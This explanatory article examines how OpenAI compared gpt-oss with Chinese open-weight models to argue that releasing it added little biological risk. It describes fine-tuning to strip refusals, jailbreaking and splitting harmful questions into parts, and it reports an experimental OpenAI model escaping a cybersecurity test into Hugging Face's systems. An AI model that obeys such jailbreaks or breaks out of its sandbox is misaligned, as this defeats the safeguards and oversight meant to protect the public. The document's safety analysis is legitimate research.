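# Chinese open-weight models as baselines in Western developers' biological-risk arguments

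## Open weights, marginal risk and tests of biological capability

In August 2025 the American company OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download for free. Before the release, its researchers tested whether the larger model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that three Chinese models already available for download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had similar biological capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes the tests behind that claim. The idea of judging a release by what it adds to the models already available predates gpt-oss.

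### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers. Developers call the numbers parameters, or weights, and set them by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is sending it to OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can monitor what people ask, ban an account, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall. (The developer may still keep the training data and methods secret, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which is why "open source" is not quite the right name.)

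The controls work only while the developer holds the sole copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what changes when others have copies. A person who runs the model on their own machine sends nothing to the developer, so the developer has no traffic to monitor and no account to ban. Hosting sites can stop offering the file, but people who already have it can keep it and pass it on. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

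The file does contain whatever the developer trained into the model, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But that tendency is stored as numbers that users can change. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can remove the refusals and costs far less than building a model from scratch. People also find wordings ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusals of closed models, but the company then has a chance to notice and respond. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

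For that reason, Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss both in the form the public would receive and after further training. As an attacker might, they trained it to remove its refusals and make its dangerous abilities as strong as they could. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It is a demanding form of elicitation, which means using training, tools or prompting to draw out a model's best performance.

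### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's capability, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools. The baseline is the existing model or tool that the release is compared with. Wallace and colleagues also call marginal risk "differential harm". They gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are out.

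If a pharmacist starts selling a strong sleeping pill without a prescription on a street where four other shops already do, the marginal risk is close to zero, since anyone who wants the pills can buy them next door. The absolute risk is unchanged, because an overdose is just as dangerous whoever sold the pills, and a pharmacist who goes by absolute risk won't sell the pills without a prescription. Conversely, if nobody else stocks some mild remedy, its marginal risk equals its absolute risk, but it may still be harmless enough to sell.

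If each developer releases a slightly more capable model and justifies it by pointing to the previous developer's release, no single step adds much risk, but the series ends with a model that none of them would have released at the start. The accepted level of capability rises with each release and does not fall. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger and advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

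### The idea in 2024

Marginal risk became a test for open models in 2023 and 2024, during arguments over whether systems such as Meta's Llama 2 were safe to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* had twenty-five authors, some from universities and some from organizations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the marginal-risk recommendation to an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others.

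Their complaint was that the research on danger left out half of the calculation. A study might show that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The same information might be on the public internet, in which case the study has not shown that the model makes anyone more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked assessors to work out how far open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They broke the work into six steps:

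1. Name the threat, and say who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that society already has.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong. In two worked examples, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one from fake sexual images of real people. They also said that the framework was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

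The NTIA report followed in July 2024. President Biden had asked for it in an executive order the previous October, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with widely available weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the order. And it had to come from future open models, beyond those whose weights were already public.

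Under that last condition, the baseline is other open-weight models, which OpenAI also used a year later. Wallace and colleagues cite neither document, so this history does not show that they borrowed the idea. NTIA chose this baseline because a government cannot recall a released model. Restrictions therefore do the most good on models that are not yet out, and it makes sense to ask how much risk those would add. A company deciding whether to release its own model is in a different position because it can decline. NTIA also cautioned that this baseline "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe ones exist.

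The agency recommended monitoring rather than restrictions. It judged at the time that no model, open or closed, helped people make a biological weapon more than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI was no longer sure that this was true of its own products.

### How developers measure biological capability

Developers want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with the model than without it. The direct experiment would be to give beginners the model and see whether they could produce a pathogen, but no responsible company would run it. Laboratory studies with harmless materials are possible but take a lot of time and money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, includes them in occasional "deep dives". OpenAI relies on automated tests for routine use, partly because it now releases models so often.

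These are proxy evaluations, harmless tests used to estimate a dangerous ability. For one of them, OpenAI adapted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a public question set. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the result of the experiment, and asks how to fix the procedure. A model that can fix an ordinary experiment could presumably fix a dangerous one, and developers expect failed experiments to be one of the points where beginners get stuck.

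A score on such a test means little on its own, so OpenAI compares it with an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same questions. For ProtocolQA, the company recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives their median score as 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same 54% as the 80th percentile of the experts. Another test covers tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on it, while the experts' most common answers, taken together, scored 80%. Every model that OpenAI reported in that system card beat the lower figure and none beat the higher one, so whether the models "outperform experts" depends on which baseline is used.

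Even scoring clearly above the human baseline does not show that a model is dangerous. GPT-4o scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions, and it was released more than a year before OpenAI put any product in its High category. Answering questions is also different from doing the work. OpenAI had seven specialists each spend three to five hours with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks. They saw substantial uplift for graduate students with laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

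### OpenAI's High threshold

High capability is the line OpenAI draws in its Preparedness Framework. In biology a model reaches it when it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must also be counterfactual: it has to go beyond what the person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That date is easy to skip over, but it fixes the baseline. Chinese models that came out in 2025 make it no harder for a later model to count as High. (OpenAI has a separate rule for cases in which another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards.)

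No test score automatically triggers a High classification. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards it lists against malicious users are refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and limits on who gets access. A company probably could not keep any of these in force after releasing a model's weights, so a finding of High would have come close to ruling out the release of gpt-oss.

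In April 2025 OpenAI judged its closed reasoning model o3 to be below the High threshold in biology. But in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and according to Fortune (2025) it was the first product the company classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as High as a precaution. It reasoned in part that recent capability gains might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5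 system, and was still doing so in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5, less than three weeks after ChatGPT agent. That made o3 the obvious model to compare them with, since it was strong and OpenAI had already placed it below the High threshold. The company concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that threshold even after malicious fine-tuning.

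### The Chinese models and the plan for gpt-oss

The commercial pressure for an open model came from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Adler (2025), who once led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, judged in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that DeepSeek had roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had been previewed only four months earlier. Anthropic, a rival American developer, tested DeepSeek's model and reported that it had few if any guardrails on questions about biological weapons but was not yet very good at answering them.

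That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models to outside developers. In March he said OpenAI would release an open model. It would be the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) called it a strategic response to open competition. At the launch Altman spoke of an open "AI stack created in the United States".

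By then DeepSeek had company. The three models that OpenAI used as baselines were these:

- DeepSeek R1-0528 is an update to R1 that DeepSeek released on May 28, 2025, and NVIDIA (2025) gives its size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. (Some listings say 685 billion because, as SemiAnalysis explains, they count an extra module.)
- Qwen 3 Thinking is a reasoning model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, with a release date of July 25, 2025 in Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* and, by the count of its developers at Qwen, 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.
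- Kimi K2 is a model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2025, and it is the largest of the three, at about four times the size of Alibaba's according to ActuIA.

Wallace and colleagues write only "Qwen3 Thinking", which probably refers to the dedicated "Thinking" model that Alibaba released in July. Alibaba had released an earlier Qwen 3 in April, but Willison (2025) explained in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* that it combined reasoning and ordinary answers in a single model. The July date also fits because OpenAI's team said it left Qwen and Kimi out of one set of outside tests because both had appeared after that work was complete.

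All three are bigger than gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active, and runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two of the three had been public for only a few weeks when OpenAI cited them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models on biology, but at the launch, Goldman reported, it declined to compare them on general performance and left that to others.

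## How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capability of open models in general. The Chinese models matter only to the second question, because High is a fixed threshold.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models only in biology, where its models were close to the High threshold. Of the dangerous abilities OpenAI tested, gpt-oss did best in biology, and the company had just begun to treat one of its own products as High there. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only baseline, because even OpenAI's best released models were still well short of High.

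Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, how much capability stronger elicitation could add, and how easily outsiders could achieve the same gains once they had the weights. They did not try to decide whether to release the model, and they left the overall judgment of risk to OpenAI's wider process.

### The attacker and the fine-tuned models

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of that harm when anyone can train the refusals away, so Wallace and colleagues instead considered what an attacker could do with the model.

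They assumed a capable one. This person or group understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. What they cannot do is build a model as good as gpt-oss from nothing. (OpenAI's own training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips.)

This attacker is very different from the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, who could hardly carry out the fine-tuning. But someone more skilled could do it and post the resulting model for novices to use. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. They add that assembling some of their training material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what a novice could get.

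The definition leaves some people out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that means no harm but retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions did not cover that case.

To simulate an attacker, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss this way on a wide range of problems, so the researchers expected more training to improve it in particular areas but not to raise its general ability much.

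The researchers trained one version of the model only to stop refusing, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They found that they could do this without lowering its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For a stronger version, they also used biology material from public datasets and experts to train the model to search the web as it reasoned. They gave it extra practice at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that it lagged furthest behind experts on that task. The comparisons with o3 and the Chinese models mostly use this stronger version.

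gpt-oss's scores rose on many biology tests as the training went on. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, and less of it to the specialist material. This partly answers their question about how easily others could do the same, since researchers had already shown that fine-tuning can remove refusals from any open model.

OpenAI looked for further capability in two other ways and found little. In one, it had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which did not raise the model's scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

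The other experiment tested whether limiting gpt-oss's training data had made it less capable in biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, after removing o4-mini's refusals too. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had apparently not made gpt-oss less capable. The researchers cautiously suggested that an attacker might therefore make few quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

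### The baselines and the delayed release

The team used a version of o3 without refusals as the closed baseline. They treated its performance as a generous estimate of what an attacker could get out of o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

OpenAI tested the three Chinese models without any malicious fine-tuning. It also notes that in its biorisk comparison the Chinese models had no web access, while o3 and the gpt-oss versions did, which affects how much the comparison can prove. To partly address this for DeepSeek, OpenAI used Deep Research, a tool from the American AI search company Perplexity, to estimate how an open model would do with web access. Public statements from Perplexity's chief executive implied that the tool ran on DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

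At first, OpenAI mainly considered R1-0528 as a baseline. It added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through the work.

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in the week of July 14, 2025. On July 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety testing, especially to review "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, explained the high standard by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Alibaba released the July version of Qwen 3 Thinking on July 25, and OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5.

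Altman did not mention Chinese models in his announcement, as The Decoder reported it, and OpenAI does not mention the delay in its description of how it chose its baselines. But if OpenAI had released gpt-oss in the week it originally planned, that version of Qwen 3 Thinking would not yet have existed, and the comparison would have included at most two of the three Chinese models.

### The biology tests

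OpenAI ran five biology tests of its own. Wallace and colleagues report four of them, and the model card adds a virology test. These were the human baselines, with the place of fine-tuned gpt-oss beside each:

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
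| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Pick answers that depend on know-how people rarely write down | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error in a published protocol | 42% (median expert); 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |
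| Virology troubleshooting | Answer questions about virology experiments that went wrong | 40% (average) | Above |

In the last column, the model generally did well at recalling and organizing knowledge but fell short of experts at working out why a procedure had failed. Its ranking against the Chinese models varied from test to test.

Of the tests, Gryphon Free Response most closely resembles the actual danger. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and a language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI checked the model's grading against a biosecurity expert's judgment.

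The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The Chinese models also refused, so OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from them. After fine-tuning removed gpt-oss's refusals, Wallace and colleagues found that it scored about the same as all three Chinese models, with differences small enough to be due to chance. o3 did somewhat better. Anyone who could jailbreak one of the Chinese models could already get about as much help of this kind as the fine-tuned gpt-oss could give.

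The tacit-knowledge test, which OpenAI also made with Gryphon Scientific, is multiple choice. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and others might require talking to the right specialist. Neither company has published the questions, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as Kimi K2 on the test.

Wallace and colleagues put fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on this test, the only in-house test on which they found gpt-oss ahead, but OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. The most likely explanation is that the paper covers a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one. Wallace and colleagues warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable, and a one-point difference is in any case too small to mean much.

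On ProtocolQA, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. o3 scored highest, but still below the median expert. OpenAI blocked certain websites during the test so that models with web access could not look up the original protocols.

ProtocolQA counted for more than the other tests in deciding whether a model was High. METR observed that o3, which OpenAI had placed near the threshold, already beat the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. (On tacit knowledge, that must mean the lower baseline.) If a model passed ProtocolQA too, the tests would show little difference between it and a High model, so METR pressed OpenAI to check the result carefully. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again.

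Another reason to be careful with ProtocolQA is that its protocols are public. A model may have read them during training and may recognize the error from memory without understanding the experiment. To avoid this in TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps. Each scientist then introduced mistakes that people make in the lab, such as breaking up a tissue sample the wrong way, and described how the experiment turned out. After other experts checked the material, OpenAI kept 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve more scientists answered one question per protocol to set the human baseline, and the models answered the same 52 questions.

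All the models scored below the 36.4% baseline, with o3 the closest. Both the original and the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss beat all three Chinese models by a margin that Wallace and colleagues call statistically significant. This is the only one of the paper's four tests on which no Chinese model came near gpt-oss. It is also one of the harder tests to pass from memory, because the protocols are not online.

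The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology. All the models beat the average human score, and o3 scored highest. OpenAI does not describe in words how gpt-oss and the Chinese models ranked. Wallace and colleagues used SecureBio's newer version of the test instead.

OpenAI's summaries of these results are not equivalent. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI writes that on most tests at least one existing open model, as released, came close to matching the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. The results in the paper support this for three of the four tests, all except TroubleshootingBench. Later in the model card, OpenAI writes that another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most tests, but does not mention fine-tuning.

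Wallace and colleagues state the "at or near" claim more exactly, applying it to the released gpt-oss without browsing, which they consider the fairest match for the conditions of the Chinese models. They call their fine-tuned model the strongest open model on average, though nobody had fine-tuned the Chinese models in the same way. So the Chinese models came close to the model OpenAI was about to release, and somewhat less close to what a well-funded attacker could make of it.

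### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also had SecureBio test the model. Four of the tests ran automatically:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test is the newer version of the virology questions. In its original form, with images, human experts average 22%. gpt-oss cannot read images, so all the models took a set of 101 questions that need none.
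- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions on matters that only a few specialists know.

Wallace and colleagues report that, on average across the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The DeepSeek comparison relies on Perplexity's tool, and the statements they cite about that tool date from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 came out. The tool may therefore have run on an older DeepSeek model. OpenAI concedes that the browsing setup for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty.

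Besides automated questions, SecureBio gave the models longer design problems and agentic tasks, and its staff tried by hand to draw out dangerous answers. On this wider set, fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth. The comparison with R1-0528 was again uneven, because SecureBio used that model without malicious fine-tuning.

SecureBio had chosen R1-0528 as the most capable open model available at the time, and the other two Chinese models came out too late for it to test. Compared with R1-0528 alone, the fine-tuned gpt-oss looked like a modest step forward for open models. OpenAI then ran its own follow-up tests and found that the two newer models were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers had already reached this level therefore depends more on its own tests than on SecureBio's.

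### The outside review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it had done the fine-tuning. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and spent an hour questioning OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

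The review changed some of the evidence on the Chinese models. The reviewers wanted a protocol test that models could not have seen, so OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which separated gpt-oss from its Chinese rivals more clearly than any other test. OpenAI also trained the model on more protocol errors and replaced an outdated virology test. Without the review, the published results would have shown a smaller gap between gpt-oss and the Chinese models.

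OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. It had let the model make many attempts and keep the best on some tests, but did not extend this to every test because it expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA among its criteria for High, though a reviewer thought the test did not resemble real troubleshooting closely enough. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but said that no other test gave the same signal.

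The remaining item is a reviewer's suggestion to measure how well a closed and an open model would do in combination. This bears on marginal risk because someone with access to a closed model needs an open one only for questions that the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered almost all of its test questions, apart from Gryphon's, because the questions were harmless. It said the combined result would therefore reveal little about malicious requests.

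METR made 17 recommendations and later published its own account of the review. According to that account, OpenAI accepted suggestions on elicitation and further tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could push gpt-oss-120b to High, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether its weights should be released. Its account does not discuss the comparison with Chinese models, so METR's involvement cannot count as support for that part of OpenAI's argument.

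The reviewers also advised OpenAI before it ran its experiments on gpt-oss, after seeing initial results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini. After reading the published paper, METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had only partly carried out the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High, because OpenAI still had not disclosed its thresholds.

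METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because the company treats its drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading" training tools. The decision relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which Wallace and colleagues found was more capable on average than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In biology, it therefore depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was itself below High.

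OpenAI's wording varies on how much biological capability the release would add. In the model card, OpenAI concludes that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capability of open models. It acknowledges that gpt-oss had the highest score on some tests, but found that no single open model consistently beat the rest. Wallace and colleagues concede slightly more, writing that the release may add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. Elsewhere they call the marginal risk "minimal". They also caution that the measurements are noisy.

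OpenAI presented the comparison as only part of its reason for releasing the model. Wallace and colleagues released their paper on the same day as gpt-oss and wrote in the abstract that their results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they no longer mention the decision and instead write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

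## The case for comparing a release with models already available

OpenAI found that gpt-oss added at most a little to the biological help that people could already get from Chinese models. That finding does not settle whether it was a good reason to release the model. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. Stoica argues that once such models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting something comparable.

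### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best one they can get.
2. If an equally capable model is already downloadable, and nobody can recall it, withholding another leaves that person about as dangerous as before.
3. Withholding it still has a cost, because researchers, businesses and defenders go without it.
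4. A developer should therefore release the model unless it would help attackers clearly more than what they already have.

The first two steps can be written as a formula. If the best existing model has capability *b* and the new model has capability *c*, an attacker who picks the better of the two has max(*b*, *c*), so the release adds max(*b*, *c*) − *b*. This is zero whenever *c* is no greater than *b*, however dangerous both models are. Good safety training in the new model hardly affects the result, since an attacker who can strip the refusals from gpt-oss can do the same to Qwen.

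An attacker can use different models for different jobs, so a developer has to compare its model with the available ones on each job. A new model that is worse on average but better at working out why an experiment failed still adds to what an attacker can do. gpt-oss's clear lead on TroubleshootingBench is therefore a problem for OpenAI's argument, even though at least one Chinese model came close on each of the paper's other tests.

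Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company cannot step in once the weights are out. OpenAI has options between releasing and withholding a closed model such as ChatGPT agent, but with open weights it makes a single decision, so it makes sense to ask what that decision would change.

But the same fact can support more caution. Because a mistake with an open model is permanent, there is a reason to want a wide margin of safety whatever other models are already available. Wallace and colleagues advise considering absolute risk as well, but they do not work through this objection.

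### What people would lose

The most prominent benefit claimed for Western open models is that they give companies an alternative to Chinese ones. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on their joint investigation. The two chairmen concluded that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American systems. They found no American open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance the market wants, and the report's first group of recommendations is about building one.

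The House chairmen's examples of American companies using Chinese open-weight models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen compare this with American carriers buying Chinese telecommunications equipment because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

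This is a real benefit, but it does not reduce the danger from biological weapons, because an attacker can still download Qwen after a company switches to gpt-oss. The chairmen also reached their conclusion more than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, so one American release had evidently not met the demand. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, an August 2026 article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Hsu calls for the United States and its allies to publish open models at scale and commit to a dependable schedule of new versions, so that companies know a better American model is coming.

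Having the weights brings other benefits. The privacy that makes misuse hard to catch also lets a hospital or a law firm process confidential records without passing them to another company. Lower cost is another benefit. Hall cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models there were Chinese and open-weight.

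Defenders and researchers sometimes need a model that will not refuse. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Stoica also objects on political grounds to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

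These benefits, like the risks, should be measured against what Chinese models already provide. If those models were good enough to make the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, they were also good enough for much of the research and private use that people wanted gpt-oss for. Hugging Face, for example, got what it needed from a Chinese model. The marginal benefit of gpt-oss comes from what the Chinese models lack. Its American origin matters to a company that worries about Beijing but very little to a terrorist, so it adds benefit without adding much risk. Its small size could add both, because a model that runs on one chip is convenient for a start-up and for an attacker with little money. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only test scores and that ease of use could also affect the marginal risk.

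### Greenblatt's argument from larger risks

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a case for tolerating open models that does not depend on Chinese ones. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with biological and similar weapons.

Greenblatt estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. His baseline is a world in which nobody releases such models and closed models have good safeguards. There would be no such attack in most years, but there might be a catastrophe in a few. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An extra 0.1% would mean 30,000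 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require about 0.33%, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. The estimate depends heavily on how many even slightly competent people would try, which nobody knows.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a cost of roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. If these were the only considerations, he would call the releases harmful.

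The danger from far more powerful AI later on changes Greenblatt's answer. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will take control from humans, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across the possible outcomes. Open models could reduce that danger because researchers outside the companies can retrain them, study versions without refusals and examine their inner workings. They also show the public what AI can do. He concludes that the help with these larger risks probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons.

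A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of such releases would break even if it cut that toll by one part in 16,000. It is hard to be confident that any effect on AI safety is smaller than that, or that the effect is good. Greenblatt concedes that open models may help outsiders make AI more powerful, which could make a takeover more likely, and he does not fully defend his view of the balance. Because such a small effect would outweigh the harm, the argument depends on whether open models help or hurt overall, and the evidence on that is thin. One critic said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their most capable weights.

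Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, and he would consider one an aggressive step for a company to take on its own. He advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against the releases either. He expects to change his mind about models that greatly speed up AI research, can copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up work on new biological weapons. He also says the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

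All this concerns models that have crossed roughly the threshold OpenAI calls High, and OpenAI says that gpt-oss has not. OpenAI used o3 to support that judgment, but Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, properly elicited, had already crossed a similar threshold.

### What Chinese developers take from Western models

Stoica's argument assumes that Chinese models would be just as available if Western developers didn't release their own. This was almost trivially true for gpt-oss, since all three Chinese models were already online. The assumption is less safe for later releases because Chinese developers learn from Western models.

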